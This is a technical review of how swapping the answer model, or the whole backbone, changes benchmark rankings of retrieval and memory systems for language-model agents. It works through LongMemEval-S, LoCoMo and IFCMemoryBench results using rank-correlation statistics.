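# How the choice of answer model and prompt changes benchmark rankings of retrieval and memory methods

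## What is being compared, and what counts as a reversal

A language model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its prompt. Other information, such as a company's files or a user's past remarks to an assistant, has to be added to the prompt. A retrieval method selects passages from a store of text and adds them to the prompt. A memory system first processes past conversations or actions into its own store and later retrieves from it. To compare these methods, researchers usually have a language model, called the answer model, answer a fixed set of questions using what each method supplies. They then rank the methods by the share of correct answers.

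A method's benchmark score depends on both the method and the answer model. Changing the answer model or its instructions shifts the scores and sometimes the ranking. In *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory for building projects, one memory system led with Grok answering and another led with Gemini, although both models worked from the same stored memory.

### From a conversation to a score

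*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in three formulas. Ingestion *I* turns the history *H* into a memory, *M = I(H)*. Given a question *q*, retrieval *R* selects the relevant material, *C = R(q, M)*. Generation *G* produces the answer, *ŷ = G(q, C)*. A benchmark adds a fourth step, in which a judge compares *ŷ* with a reference answer.

One example from *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates all four. A user mentions to an assistant that they listen to audiobooks on their commute, "which takes 45 minutes each way". In a later session, the user asks how long the commute is. The reference answer is 45 minutes each way.

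The simplest way to store the conversation is to cut it into chunks of a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an embedding for each chunk, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. No language model writes anything at this stage. A memory system that stores extracted facts needs a construction model, a language model that reads the session and writes down facts such as the user's 45-minute commute each way. If it writes only that the user likes audiobooks, the commute time is not stored, and no later step can recover it.

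When the question arrives, the software returns the few stored items closest to it. Wang (2026), in *MemDelta*, ran a version of the commute question with two embedding models and otherwise identical code. With the smaller one, MiniLM, the search returned a passage from a different context that mentioned "an hour each way", and the answer was wrong. With an OpenAI embedding model, it returned the passage with the 45 minutes. Many systems use no language model for this step, but Zhou and Han (2025), in *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, have one filter the candidates after the search. Wu and colleagues tried using one before the search to turn expressions such as "last weekend" into date ranges.

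The answer model then receives the question, the retrieved material and an answer prompt, which tells it how to use the material and what form its answer should take. Finally, a judge, usually another language model, marks the answer. A program that checked for identical wording would reject a correct paraphrase such as "three quarters of an hour in each direction", so Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, with separate instructions for several types of question. Its verdicts matched those of human experts more than 97% of the time.

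A change of model can therefore affect any of the four steps, depending on the method. Chunk retrieval with embeddings needs a language model only to answer and to judge. Fact extraction also relies heavily on one to build the store. Wang counted over 1,000 calls for each history that went into Mem0, a widely used memory system. In an answer-model swap, the researcher keeps the stored memory and changes only the answer model. In a full swap, the researcher changes the backbone, the model on which the whole system runs, so the stored memory and the answering both change. The two experiments are the same for plain chunk retrieval, which has no model-written memory, but they can give different results for a memory system, and "we tested three models" could describe either one.

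### The kinds of method

How much the answer models' inputs differ is easiest to see in a single experiment. Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, gave one long conversation to seven methods:

| Method | What it stores | What the answer model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | the conversation | all of it |
| BM25 (keyword search) | the single turns | the 8 best turns, each with 2 neighbours on either side |
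| Mem0 | extracted facts | the 200 best facts |
| Zep | a graph of dated relations | the 20 best links |
| Coding agents (Pi, Codex, Claude Code) | the conversation, as a file | whatever their tools read |

Putting the full history in the prompt loses nothing, but the answer model has to find the one relevant remark, and the history has to fit in the model's context window, the longest prompt it can take. Plain retrieval, which most papers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), also keeps the original words but shows the answer model only a small part of them. The search can use embeddings or keywords. BM25, a keyword-search formula from the 1990s, ranks passages higher when they share rare words with the question. *Reproducing LightMem* (2026) notes that retrieval over raw turns skips the construction stage but depends more on the retriever.

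Extracted facts are short and can combine things a user said months apart, but they may omit a detail that a later question depends on. Graphs divide information into even smaller pieces. Zhou and Han give the example of a man called Bob who goes to a symposium in Tokyo. Their own system stores the trip as one sentence containing the person, place, purpose and month. A graph of relations stores it as separate links, such as "Bob attended the symposium", "Bob stayed in Tokyo" and "the stay lasted five days". The search must then find several links, and the answer model must combine them.

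Coding agents keep the raw conversation as a file and search it with their own tools. Because the answer model also does the retrieval, swapping it changes which passages are found.

Papers label these methods inconsistently. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) classifies HippoRAG 2, which searches a graph, as a retrieval method, while He and colleagues classify it as a memory system. What a method stores and what it shows the answer model describe it better than its label does.

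### LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S

Two test sets dominate comparisons of memory systems, and Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, still built on both in November 2026.

Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced LoCoMo in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. They gave each language-model agent a persona and a timeline of life events, had pairs of agents talk over many sessions, and had human annotators correct the conversations. The version now in use has 10 conversations, which average 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens each by the count in *AMA* (2026). A current model can easily take a conversation of that length in one prompt.

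LoCoMo has 1,986 questions. Each of the 841 single-hop questions can be answered from one remark, while the 282 multi-hop questions require the answer model to combine several. Another 321 are about dates and durations, and 96 open-domain questions also require general knowledge. The remaining 446 are adversarial, and the right response is to decline to answer. Tanguturi (2026), in *ATANT v1.1*, found that 444 of these have an empty reference answer. Researchers usually leave out the adversarial questions and report on the other 1,540, as *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) does. Scores per category need some care because the data file numbers the categories without naming them. Tanguturi treats category 1 as single-hop, while Zhou and Han treat it as multi-hop.

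LongMemEval-S, the shorter version of LongMemEval, has 500 questions, each with a history of its own. Wu and colleagues hid the sessions that contain the evidence among unrelated chats, up to about 115,000 tokens per question. Wang counted 39 to 66 sessions in each history and the following numbers of questions:

| Question type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Said by the user in one session | 70 | How long is my commute? |
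| Said by the assistant in one session | 56 | Which romantic restaurant in Rome did you recommend? |
| Preference | 30 | Which accessories would suit my camera equipment? |
| Several sessions | 133 | How many musical instruments do I own? |
| Updated knowledge | 78 | Where did I go on my most recent family trip? |
| Temporal reasoning | 133 | How many months since I last visited a museum with a friend? |

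Thirty of the 500 questions have a false premise, which the answer model should point out. For example, one asks about a fish tank that the user never mentioned.

A memory system builds only ten stores for LoCoMo and answers about 150 questions from each, but for LongMemEval-S it builds a new store for every question. Building each one with Mem0 took Wang about two hours, which is partly why the comparison with Mem0 covers only 88 questions. Simple methods can work on both sets. He et al. found that matching rare keywords alone scored above 50% on some of the memory benchmarks they tried, which leaves less room for complex systems to do better.

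### Main effects, interactions and reversals

Suppose methods A and B answer the same questions, first with a small answer model and then with a strong one. The table gives invented scores, in per cent correct, for the small model and for two possible outcomes with the strong model.

| | Small answer model | Strong answer model, outcome 1 | Strong answer model, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 | 72 | 72 |
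| Method B | 54 | 66 | 77 |
| Gap (A minus B) | +6 | +6 | −5 |

The main effect of a factor is the difference it makes, averaged over the settings of the other factor. In outcome 1 the strong model adds 12 points to each method, so the main effect of the answer model is 12 points. The main effect of the method is 6 points in favour of A, and the order of the methods is the same with both models. Someone who had run only the small model would have chosen the right method but underestimated its score with the strong model.

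In outcome 2 the strong model helps A by 12 points and B by 23. The gap between the methods now depends on the answer model, which statisticians call an interaction. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two gaps, −5 − 6 = −11 points. It is also a reversal, because the gap changes sign. The main effect of the method is now the average of +6 and −5, half a point in favour of A. That average suggests the methods are about equal, but they differ by 5 or 6 points, depending on the model.

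Many interactions do not reverse the order of two methods. If B had scored 70 with the strong model, the gap would have narrowed from 6 points to 2, an interaction of −4, and A would still be ahead. If the gap is *g* with one model and the interaction is *d*, the gap with the other model is *g + d*, so the order flips when *d* has the opposite sign to *g* and is larger in size. An interaction of −4 would reverse the order of two methods 3 points apart but not 6 points apart, so methods with close scores can change places even when the answer model favours one only slightly.

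### Comparing whole rankings

With more than two methods, one number for the agreement between two rankings is convenient. Kendall's tau counts pairs. For *n* methods there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs. It is +1 for identical rankings and −1 for a ranking turned upside down. Here are four methods with invented scores:

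| Method | Small answer model | Strong answer model |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts | 66 (1st) | 78 (3rd) |
| Chunk retrieval | 63 (2nd) | 84 (1st) |
| Full history | 58 (3rd) | 81 (2nd) |
| Graph | 45 (4th) | 70 (4th) |

Four methods make six pairs. Facts beat both chunks and the full history with the small model but lose to both with the strong one, so two pairs reverse. The other four pairs keep their order, with chunks ahead of the full history and the graph behind the other three methods. Tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

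Spearman's rho instead uses the difference *d* between each method's places in the two rankings. For *n* methods with no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). Facts moved two places, chunks and the full history one each, and the graph none, so the squares add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6 and rho is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4. Squaring gives large moves extra weight. *DyadMem* (2026) uses rho to check whether a ranking of language models stays similar when the judge changes. Across three judges, rho never fell below 0.988, and no model moved more than three places.

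Both numbers are coarse when there are few methods. With four methods and no ties, tau has only seven possible values, and a single swapped pair lowers it from 1 to 0.67. Neither number reflects how far apart the scores are, so a swap between methods a tenth of a point apart counts as much as one between methods that were ten points apart. Neither depends on where in the ranking a swap happens, so swapping the top two methods lowers tau exactly as much as swapping the last two, though only the swap at the top matters to someone who wants to pick the best method.

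### The practical question

Few researchers can afford to run every comparison with every model. Peng included one full LoCoMo conversation in the prompt for each of its 152 questions, which cost $0.43 in total with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and $17.84 with Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Because of cost and rate limits, Wang ran the full set of methods with GPT-4o-mini but only selected comparisons with Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Published rankings therefore often come from one answer model, frequently a small and cheap one, while readers plan to use another. Those readers need to know when a ranking will hold with the model they plan to use.

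## Changing only the answer model

The easiest way to test whether a ranking depends on the answer model is to keep what each method has stored and have a second model answer the same questions. Four papers from 2026 include such a test. In one, the top two methods swapped places by a clear margin, while in the other three most of the order stayed the same.

### How to run the swap

The researcher builds each method's store once, with one construction model, and reuses a saved copy with each answer model. Building the store is the slow part for a system like Mem0, so testing a second answer model adds little time. Building a new store for the second model would also make it harder to attribute a change in score to the answer model, because a language model may extract different facts from the same conversation each time. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SubtleMemory*, reran six memory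 systems from scratch with the same models. No system's total score changed by more than 1.6 points, but between 4% and 9% of the marks on individual questions changed.

In many systems, the software searches with the question as written and returns the closest items, so the answer model doesn't affect what is retrieved. The researcher can then run the search once, save the exact text each method returns, including its order and dates, and send that text to every answer model. Some memory systems return a finished answer instead of the retrieved text. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, Ding and Wu (2026) handled this by calling the retrieval function on its own, where a system had one, and passing its output to one common answer model.

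The researcher changes the answer model and keeps everything else the same, including the answer prompt, the judge and the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is). The researcher records each method's score on every question with every model, then compares the gap between each pair of methods across the models.

To show how the answer model affects rankings, a comparison has to run every method with each model, and published tables often don't. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a deliberately simple system called BRIDGE. It writes a note on each block of conversation, searches the notes and original text together, and gives the answer model ten blocks in date order, three of them in the original words. With GPT-4o answering, BRIDGE scored 84.6% on LongMemEval-S, 1.4 points behind EmergenceMem, the best previously published system. With Gemini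 3 Flash writing both the notes and the answers, BRIDGE scored 90.9%, 4.9 points ahead. These results don't show that changing the model reverses the ranking, because the EmergenceMem score still came from GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison is not like for like.

### What the swap isolates and what it leaves out

With the store and the retrieved text both fixed, any change in a method's score comes from how the answer model uses the text, apart from chance. Liu and colleagues ran BRIDGE on LongMemEval-S with two models writing the notes and three models answering, and the grid makes the division of labour visible (per cent correct):

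| Model that answers | Notes by GPT-4.1 mini | Notes by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4o | 84.8 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.0 | 91.0 |

All the cells in a column share one store, so moving down a column changes only the answer model. In the first column, moving from GPT-4.1 mini to Gemini 3 Flash adds 3.8 points. A full swap, from the top left cell to the bottom right, adds 6.8 points. Of the 3 extra points, 2.2 come from the better notes and 0.8 appear only when both models change. Plain chunk retrieval could never gain these 3 points, so a ranking that stays the same after an answer-model swap can still change in a full swap.

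The separation breaks down further when the answer model writes its own search queries. *IFCMemoryBench* puts this in a formula. If *M* is the store and *f* is the search function that the memory system provides, the retrieved material is

*R* = *f*(*q*₁, *M*) ∪ *f*(*q*₂, *M*) ∪ … ∪ *f*(*q*ₖ, *M*)

The answer model chooses both the queries *q*₁ to *q*ₖ and their number *k*, so two models can retrieve different text from the same store. An experiment can let each model search the same store, which is closer to real use, or give every model the same retrieved text, which measures only how well each model reads.

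### The reversal in IFCMemoryBench

*IFCMemoryBench* has 143 questions about building projects. To answer one, a model needs data from a digital model of the building, which it reads with a query program, and project facts that a user mentioned in earlier chats. Each question has about 28 of these chats. For example, a question about a structure's carbon footprint may need quantities from the building model and an emission factor from a chat.

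The researchers gave the answer model three kinds of memory. Two, Mem0 and Graphiti (the graph software behind Zep), come with a search tool that the answer model calls. The third, file memory, is a text file in which a language model summarizes the old chats, reading them one at a time and citing the original message for each fact. The software puts the whole file in the prompt, so the answer model doesn't need to search it, but it can look up the cited messages in an archive.

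In the main comparison, Grok-4.3 wrote all the stores and answered the questions. The researchers then replaced only the answer model with Gemini 3.5 Flash and reused the stores verbatim. An answer counts as right only if the judge finds it correct, complete and relevant.

| | Grok-4.3 (95% interval) | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 32.4 (25.2–40.5) | 47 |
| File with citations | 24.5 (18.2–32.1) | 58 |
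| Graphiti | 21.0 (15.1–28.4) | 25 |

Mem0 led the file by 8 points with Grok and trailed it by 11 with Gemini, so the gap moved by about 19 points.

The researchers attribute the result to search effort. Gemini sent 8.1 queries per question to Mem0, against 1.7 for Grok, and so found more. But more searching in Mem0 should help Mem0, and Mem0 is the method that lost its lead. The judge's separate marks make the puzzle clearer (per cent of questions, Grok first, then Gemini):

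| | Mem0 | File with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved memory covers the key facts | 49 → 72 | 43 → 66 |
| Answer correct | 44 → 56 | 30 → 60 |
| Answer complete | 33 → 51 | 30 → 65 |
| Answer relevant | 100 → 90 | 100 → 96 |

Coverage rose by 23 points for both methods, and Mem0 stayed ahead on it with both models. The file overtook Mem0 only in its share of correct answers, which doubled. The reversal therefore seems to come mostly from how Gemini used the material it had. The researchers point to the citations, which let a model check a fact against the original message. Gemini presumably looked up more of the archive, which would also explain why coverage rose for the file even though both models had it in full from the start. This is an inference, since the published scores do not separate the file's contribution from the archive's.

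Mem0 and the file trade the lead when the answer model changes, but their intervals overlap with both models. The overlap is wide with Grok. With Gemini, the same formula applied to the rounded scores gives roughly 39–55 for Mem0 and 50–66 for the file. The reported paired test compares Gemini with Grok on one method at a time, not Mem0 with the file. The gain in that test is very unlikely to be chance for Mem0 and for the file, but is uncertain for Graphiti. The gap between Mem0 and the file shifts by 19 points, with a standard error of about 8 points in a rough calculation that treats the four scores as independent. By that measure, the shift in the gap is better established than either lead.

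The file also overtook Mem0 with Grok in two tests that kept the answer model the same. All the scores above come from stores built from the user's messages and the assistant's final replies. When the researchers built the stores from the user's messages alone, where they had planted all the facts that mattered, the file scored 54.4% and Mem0 52.4%. When they kept the original material but told both systems what a memory for building projects should contain, the file reached 35.7% and Mem0 fell to 28.2%.

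Grok-4.3 judged both its own answers and Gemini's, and language-model judges can favour answers from their own family. That bias could have produced this reversal only if it differed between methods, because marking down all of Gemini's answers equally would leave the file ahead. A human expert checked 40 of the judge's marks on Grok's answers and agreed with 38, but nobody checked its marks on Gemini's.

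### Rankings that mostly held

Wang and colleagues tested six memory systems on questions about memories that complement, resemble or contradict one another. To check the effect of the answer model, they used 315 questions from two long chat histories and tried four models that differed in developer or size. The last row gives the scores when they gave the model the right chats directly.

| | GPT-5.4 | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi-K2.5 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
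|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 65.1 | 67.3 |
| A-Mem | 67.9 | 63.8 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
| EverMemOS | 66.0 | 59.4 | 60.6 | 67.3 |
| MemOS | 56.8 | 54.3 | 47.9 | 53.0 |
| MIRIX | 45.4 | 38.4 | 39.7 | 41.6 |
| MemoBase | 28.3 | 23.8 | 25.4 | 25.1 |
| Right chats supplied | 82.2 | 76.5 | 79.7 | 79.0 |

Spearman's rho between the rankings from any two models lies between 0.899 and 1.000, with a mean of 0.945. Only the top three systems change order, and the other twelve of the fifteen pairs of systems keep their order with every model. The lowest value, 0.899, comes from a tie between Mem0 and EverMemOS with Qwen.

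The top system does change with the answer model, though. Mem0 comes first with two of the models and A-Mem with the other two, always by 1 to 2.5 points. On the full set of 1,522 questions, A-Mem leads by a point with GPT-5.4 and Mem0 leads by a point with gpt-oss-120b. Mem0 leads with GPT-5.4 on the 315 questions but not on the full set, so when scores are this close, the choice of questions matters as much as the choice of model.

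Wang and colleagues do not say whether they reused the stored memories for the two extra models. Each system kept the same construction model throughout, so the test is at least close to changing only the answer model, though any rebuilding of the memories may have added some variation.

Ding and Wu replayed the same stored memories with two answer models, first Gemini 3 Flash and then Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model. Their 224 questions test whether a system accepts a valid update and resists an unreliable one, such as a rumour or an out-of-date tool report. For reference, they also ran both models on plain retrieval and on the full history.

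| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-32B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 88.8 | 78.1 | −10.7 |
| A-Mem | 88.4 | 72.8 | −15.6 |
| Cognee | 81.7 | 68.3 | −13.4 |
| Plain retrieval | 68.3 | 59.4 | −8.9 |
| LangMem | 65.2 | 60.3 | −4.9 |
| Graphiti | 62.5 | 61.6 | −0.9 |
| MemoryOS | 60.3 | 51.8 | −8.5 |
| Mem0 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 0.0 |

For the six memory systems, rho is 0.94 and Kendall's tau is 0.87. Only LangMem and Graphiti swap ranks, and their scores with Gemini were too close to tell apart statistically. Ding and Wu conclude that the behaviour they measured is a property of the stored memory, not of the model that reads it.

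That holds for the order of the methods but not for the gaps between them. A-Mem lost almost 16 points with the weaker model and Graphiti lost one, so A-Mem's lead over Graphiti shrank from 26 points to 11. Qwen was as good as Gemini at stating the current value of a fact but, even with the full history in its prompt, far worse at saying where a value came from or whether a conflicting value should count. Keeping the source of each fact helps a system on those questions, but it helps less when the answer model is weak.

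The correlation also leaves out plain retrieval, which beats LangMem by 3 points and Graphiti by 6 with Gemini but trails them by 1 and 2 points with Qwen. Adding it as a seventh method brings the number of reversed pairs to three out of 21 and lowers tau to 0.71. The score gaps are small, since one point is about two questions. But many people read such tables to learn whether a memory system is worth using instead of plain retrieval, and for two of the six systems that depends on the answer model.

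Liu and colleagues tested much wider gaps. In their tests, the user asks for work, and the answer passes only if it respects something from memory that the request does not mention. In one scenario, a user remarks in passing that every public endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) must limit how often anyone can call it, and later asks for a password-reset endpoint. The answer passes if the new endpoint has the limit. Other scenarios contain a coding style or procedure that the user demonstrates but never states. LangMem, which stores each fact separately, did better on stated rules, and BRIDGE did better on demonstrated patterns.

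| Test (20 scenarios each) | LangMem | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a stated rule | 80 | 35 |
| Respect a stated ban | 90 | 55 |
| Follow a demonstrated style | 47 | 81 |
| Follow a demonstrated procedure | 55 | 88 |

Liu and colleagues then kept the retrieved memory fixed and replaced the original answer model with either Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen2.5-7B. In all eight combinations of test and new answer model, BRIDGE and LangMem stayed in the same order as with the original model. Qwen2.5-7B is very small by current standards, so this is a demanding change. But the leads were 33 to 45 points, and leads that large are much easier to preserve than the order of six systems. The check also covers only this pair, although the original comparison included Graphiti and Mem0. Liu and colleagues advise against interpreting differences below about 15 points, because one scenario is worth 5 points on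 the rule tests.

A less controlled comparison in the same paper suggests that a smaller lead can also persist when the answer model changes. On EverMemBench, which asks questions about long conversations among several people, BRIDGE led MemOS by 5.7 points with GPT-4.1 mini answering and by 6.3 with Gemini 3 Flash, even though BRIDGE's score rose from about 48% to 66%. The MemOS scores come from the benchmark's publication, so the two systems were not tested under a common procedure.

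### What separates the reversal from the stable rankings

None of the four papers tested why some orders hold and others do not, so what follows is inference from comparing their designs. Three of them publish enough scores to calculate how far the gap between any two methods moved when the answer model changed:

| | Gap between best and worst memory system | Largest shift in any gap | Widest lead that reversed |
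|---|---|---|---|
| *IFCMemoryBench* | 11 (Grok) | about 30 | 11 |
| Ding and Wu | 47 (Gemini) | 16 | 6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 41 (GPT-5.4) | 10 | 2.5 |

The tests differ most clearly in how widely the methods' scores were spread. In the two stable tests, changing the answer model still moved some gaps by 10 or 16 points, enough to reverse a close pair. The order held because the systems were spread over more than 40 points, and most pairs were too far apart to be reversed. In *IFCMemoryBench*, all three memory systems scored within 11 points of each other with Grok, so a large shift was almost certain to change the order. A high rho may therefore reflect the inclusion of some very weak systems. It does not show that the answer model affects all methods equally, and it is poor evidence about two systems that are 3 points apart.

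The difference in strength between the answer models explains less of the change in rankings. When Ding and Wu put the full history in the prompt, Qwen3-32B scored almost 11 points below Gemini, yet the order of the memory systems barely changed. Liu and colleagues went down to a 7-billion-parameter model, and none of the differences between methods changed sign. The two models in *IFCMemoryBench* are both large commercial ones, but they produced the only reversal in which the lead was sizeable under each model. Those two models behave very differently, however, and the fivefold difference in their number of searches would not appear in a test where models only read the text they are given.

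The remaining possible explanation is how much freedom the answer model has. In *IFCMemoryBench* it decides how often to search, what to search for and whether to check a citation. In the other three tests the memory system picks the text, and the answer model reads it. Differences between models plausibly matter more when the model makes more of the decisions, and the largest shift in the table fits that. Wang and colleagues offer a little more support, because they also ran Mem0 inside OpenClaw, an agent program that arranges the instructions and recalled memories around the question. This raised Mem0's score by 2.3 points with GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 2 points with gpt-oss-120b. Whether the program helps thus depends on the model, although the differences are so small that they could be due to chance.

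A single experiment cannot separate this explanation from the effect of how close the methods' scores were, because the test with the freest answer model also had the closest scores. It would help to save all the text each model gathered, including any archived messages it looked up, and have both models answer from both collections, for four runs per method. If the file memory comes first whenever Gemini gathered the text, regardless of which model answers, then the searching caused the reversal. If it comes first whenever Gemini writes the answer, regardless of which model gathered the text, then the reading caused it.

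## Changing the model throughout the system

A company that adopts a memory system usually runs all of it on one language model, so moving to a newer model changes both what the system stores and how it answers. He and colleagues give an example of how much the stored text can matter. A user mentioned that 500 points at a shop called FreshMart earn a $5 discount. The memory system Memory-R2 stored only that the user had been trying to shop there more often "due to the 500 points discount offer". When the user later asked how large the discount would be, the answer was $1. Plain retrieval passed on the user's own sentence, and the answer was $5.

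Let *s*(*c*, *a*) be a method's score when model *c* builds the store and model *a* answers. A full swap from model 1 to model 2 moves the score from *s*(1, 1) to *s*(2, 2), and the change has three parts:

*s*(2, 2) − *s*(1, 1) = answer effect + store effect + joint effect

The answer effect, *s*(1, 2) − *s*(1, 1), is the gain from switching to the new answer model while keeping the old store. The store effect, *s*(2, 1) − *s*(1, 1), is the gain from switching to the new store while keeping the old answer model. The joint effect is the rest of the total gain, which can arise, for example, when only the stronger answer model can use the extra detail in the better store. In BRIDGE's full swap, the answer, store and joint effects were 3.8, 2.2 and 0.8 points.

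Changing the model throughout the system affects plain chunk retrieval only through the answer effect. A memory system also has a store effect, which can add to or cancel the change that the answer effect makes to the gap between the two methods.

### The crossed design

To separate the effect of the model that builds a memory system's store from the effect of the model that answers, a researcher builds a store with each model under test, then has every model answer from every store. With three models, each memory system needs three stores and nine answering runs, while plain retrieval needs one index and three runs. Changing the model throughout the system covers only the three of those nine runs in which the same model builds the store and answers from it.

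Building the extra stores takes much longer than answering the questions. He et al. measured building time for 100 LongMemEval-S histories with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as if the software sent one request at a time. Building took from 11.6 hours for HippoRAG 2 to 126.5 hours for MemoryOS, while answering the 100 questions took between 3 minutes and 2.3 hours.

He and colleagues kept the retrieved text fixed for systems that search without a language model. They reran retrieval with the new answer model for the other systems, so the measured effect of changing the answer model in those systems includes any change in how they search.

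Studies that vary the construction model separately have mostly found modest effects. *ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested five construction models with each of five answer models on LoCoMo, and accuracy varied more with the answer model. In the full version of its system, the choice of construction model changed accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.9 points. That version goes back to the original conversation to check and complete what it has extracted, which may make it less sensitive than other systems to a poor initial extraction.

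*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) rebuilt each system's memory store with GPT-4o mini instead of Qwen3-30B and kept retrieval and answering the same. On BEAM-100K, a set of questions about long chat histories, most systems' scores changed by a few points. No memory system beat the best method of retrieving from the raw history, whichever model built the store.

*Agent Memory* (2026), a study of computing costs, found that accuracy falls smoothly for Mem0, SimpleMem and A-Mem as the construction model shrinks. Other systems require the model's output to follow a strict format, and a model that can't follow it consistently corrupts the store. MIRIX failed completely with Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. A ranking made with that model would put MIRIX last even if it performs well with a model that can follow the format.

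In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) changed the model throughout the system only for their own method, SoMem, in which a model keeps its memory as linked documents. With GPT-6 Luna both building the memory and answering questions, SoMem scored 89.0% on LoCoMo, 2.7 points ahead of the best competitor. With three other models in both roles, it scored between 91.2% and 92.7%. Changing the model therefore changed SoMem's score by up to 3.8 points, more than its lead over the best competitor.

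### Eleven memory systems on three models

He and colleagues ran eleven memory systems and plain retrieval on each of three backbones: the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B, the larger Qwen3.6-27B, and GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort. They kept the embedding model, answer prompts and judge the same throughout. For most systems, they also adjusted the number of items retrieved so that the backbone received at least roughly as large a share of the system's store as it did with plain retrieval.

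Their plain retrieval combines keyword and embedding search over chunks of about 1,000 characters, and a small model reorders the results. In a two-round version, the backbone decides whether the first chunks are enough and, if not, writes a follow-up query. These are the scores on LongMemEval-S, with each memory system's rank in brackets:

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
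| Mem-T | 71.0 (1) | 75.0 (6) | 78 (6=) |
| A-Mem | 70.4 (2) | 79.4 (1) | 84 (1=) |
| HippoRAG 2 | 68.8 (3) | 78.2 (3) | 81 (3) |
| PlugMem | 68.0 (4) | 75.8 (5) | 70 (10) |
| Memory-R2 | 65.8 (5) | 73.0 (9) | 79 (5) |
| MemoryOS | 64.6 (6) | 73.4 (8) | 80 (4) |
| MemOS | 62.0 (7) | 76.6 (4) | 78 (6=) |
| MAGMA | 60.8 (8) | 68.2 (10) | 76 (9) |
| SimpleMem | 60.2 (9) | 73.6 (7) | 84 (1=) |
| LightMem | 57.6 (10) | 78.8 (2) | 77 (8) |
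| OpenViking | 31.8 (11) | 58.8 (11) | 63 (11) |
| *Plain retrieval, one round* | 70.2 | 77.6 | 82 |
| *Plain retrieval, two rounds* | 72.2 | 81.4 | 90 |
| *Full history* | 58.6 | 68.4 | 84 |
| *Only the relevant passages* | 73.4 | 84.6 | 92.8 |

Of the 55 pairs of systems, 35 are in the same order with the 4B model and with Luna, 18 are reversed, and 2 tie with Luna (A-Mem with SimpleMem, and Mem-T with MemOS). Kendall's tau between the two rankings is therefore (35 − 18)/55, or 0.31. Counting each reversed pair under the system with the higher 4B score gives 5 for Mem-T, 1 for HippoRAG 2, 6 for PlugMem, 2 for Memory-R2, 1 each for MemoryOS and MemOS, 2 for MAGMA and 0 for the rest.

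PlugMem, SimpleMem and Mem-T are involved in 16 of the 18 reversals. For example, PlugMem led SimpleMem by 7.8 points with the 4B model (68.0 to 60.2) and by 2.2 with the 27B model, but trailed it by 14 with Luna (70 to 84). Tau among the other eight systems is 0.86.

Luna's scores in the table are whole numbers because it answered only 100 of the 500 questions, a sample chosen to keep the mix of question types. The row for the relevant passages is an exception because it leaves out questions with false premises, which have no such passages. Each question is worth one point, so a lead of one or two points with Luna is weak evidence. The change of questions could explain some of the reversals, but probably not all of them. In six of the 18 reversals, the leading system was at least 5 points ahead with each model, and PlugMem is in four of those six. The two Qwen models also answered the same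 500 questions, and their rankings agree no better with each other than with Luna's.

The same calculation for all three test sets gives the following values of tau for the eleven memory systems:

| | 4B and 27B | 27B and Luna | 4B and Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| PersonaMem-v2 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| MINT-Eval | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.29 |

In PersonaMem-v2, the model picks which of four replies best suits a particular user. MINT-Eval contains questions about histories, such as code commits and wiki revisions, with many similar, competing facts and updates. He et al. tested all three backbones on the same 934 PersonaMem-v2 questions and 1,557 MINT-Eval questions, but tau between the 4B model's ranking and Luna's is only 0.35 on PersonaMem-v2 and 0.29 on MINT-Eval. The 27B model's ranking is closer to Luna's than the 4B model's is on MINT-Eval, but not on the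 other two sets.

These values are far below the 0.87 that Ding and Wu's data gave for a change of answer model. Rebuilding the stores is one possible reason, and another is that the scores are closer together here. With the 4B model on LongMemEval-S, ten of the eleven systems score within 14 points of one another, while Ding and Wu's six systems were spread over 47 points.

For two of the eleven methods, Mem-T and Memory-R2, He and colleagues replaced only the answer model and kept the small models trained to build and search the methods' memory stores. Mem-T fell from first place with the 4B model to joint sixth with Luna, perhaps partly because its store could not improve with the backbone as the stores of the fully swapped methods could.

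### Whether memory beats plain retrieval

On LongMemEval-S, two-round plain retrieval beat every memory system with all three models. Its lead over the best memory system was 1.2 points with the 4B model, 2.0 with the 27B model and 6 with Luna. The choice among these models therefore doesn't change whether to adopt one of the memory systems for this kind of question, although the ranking of the systems is unstable across models.

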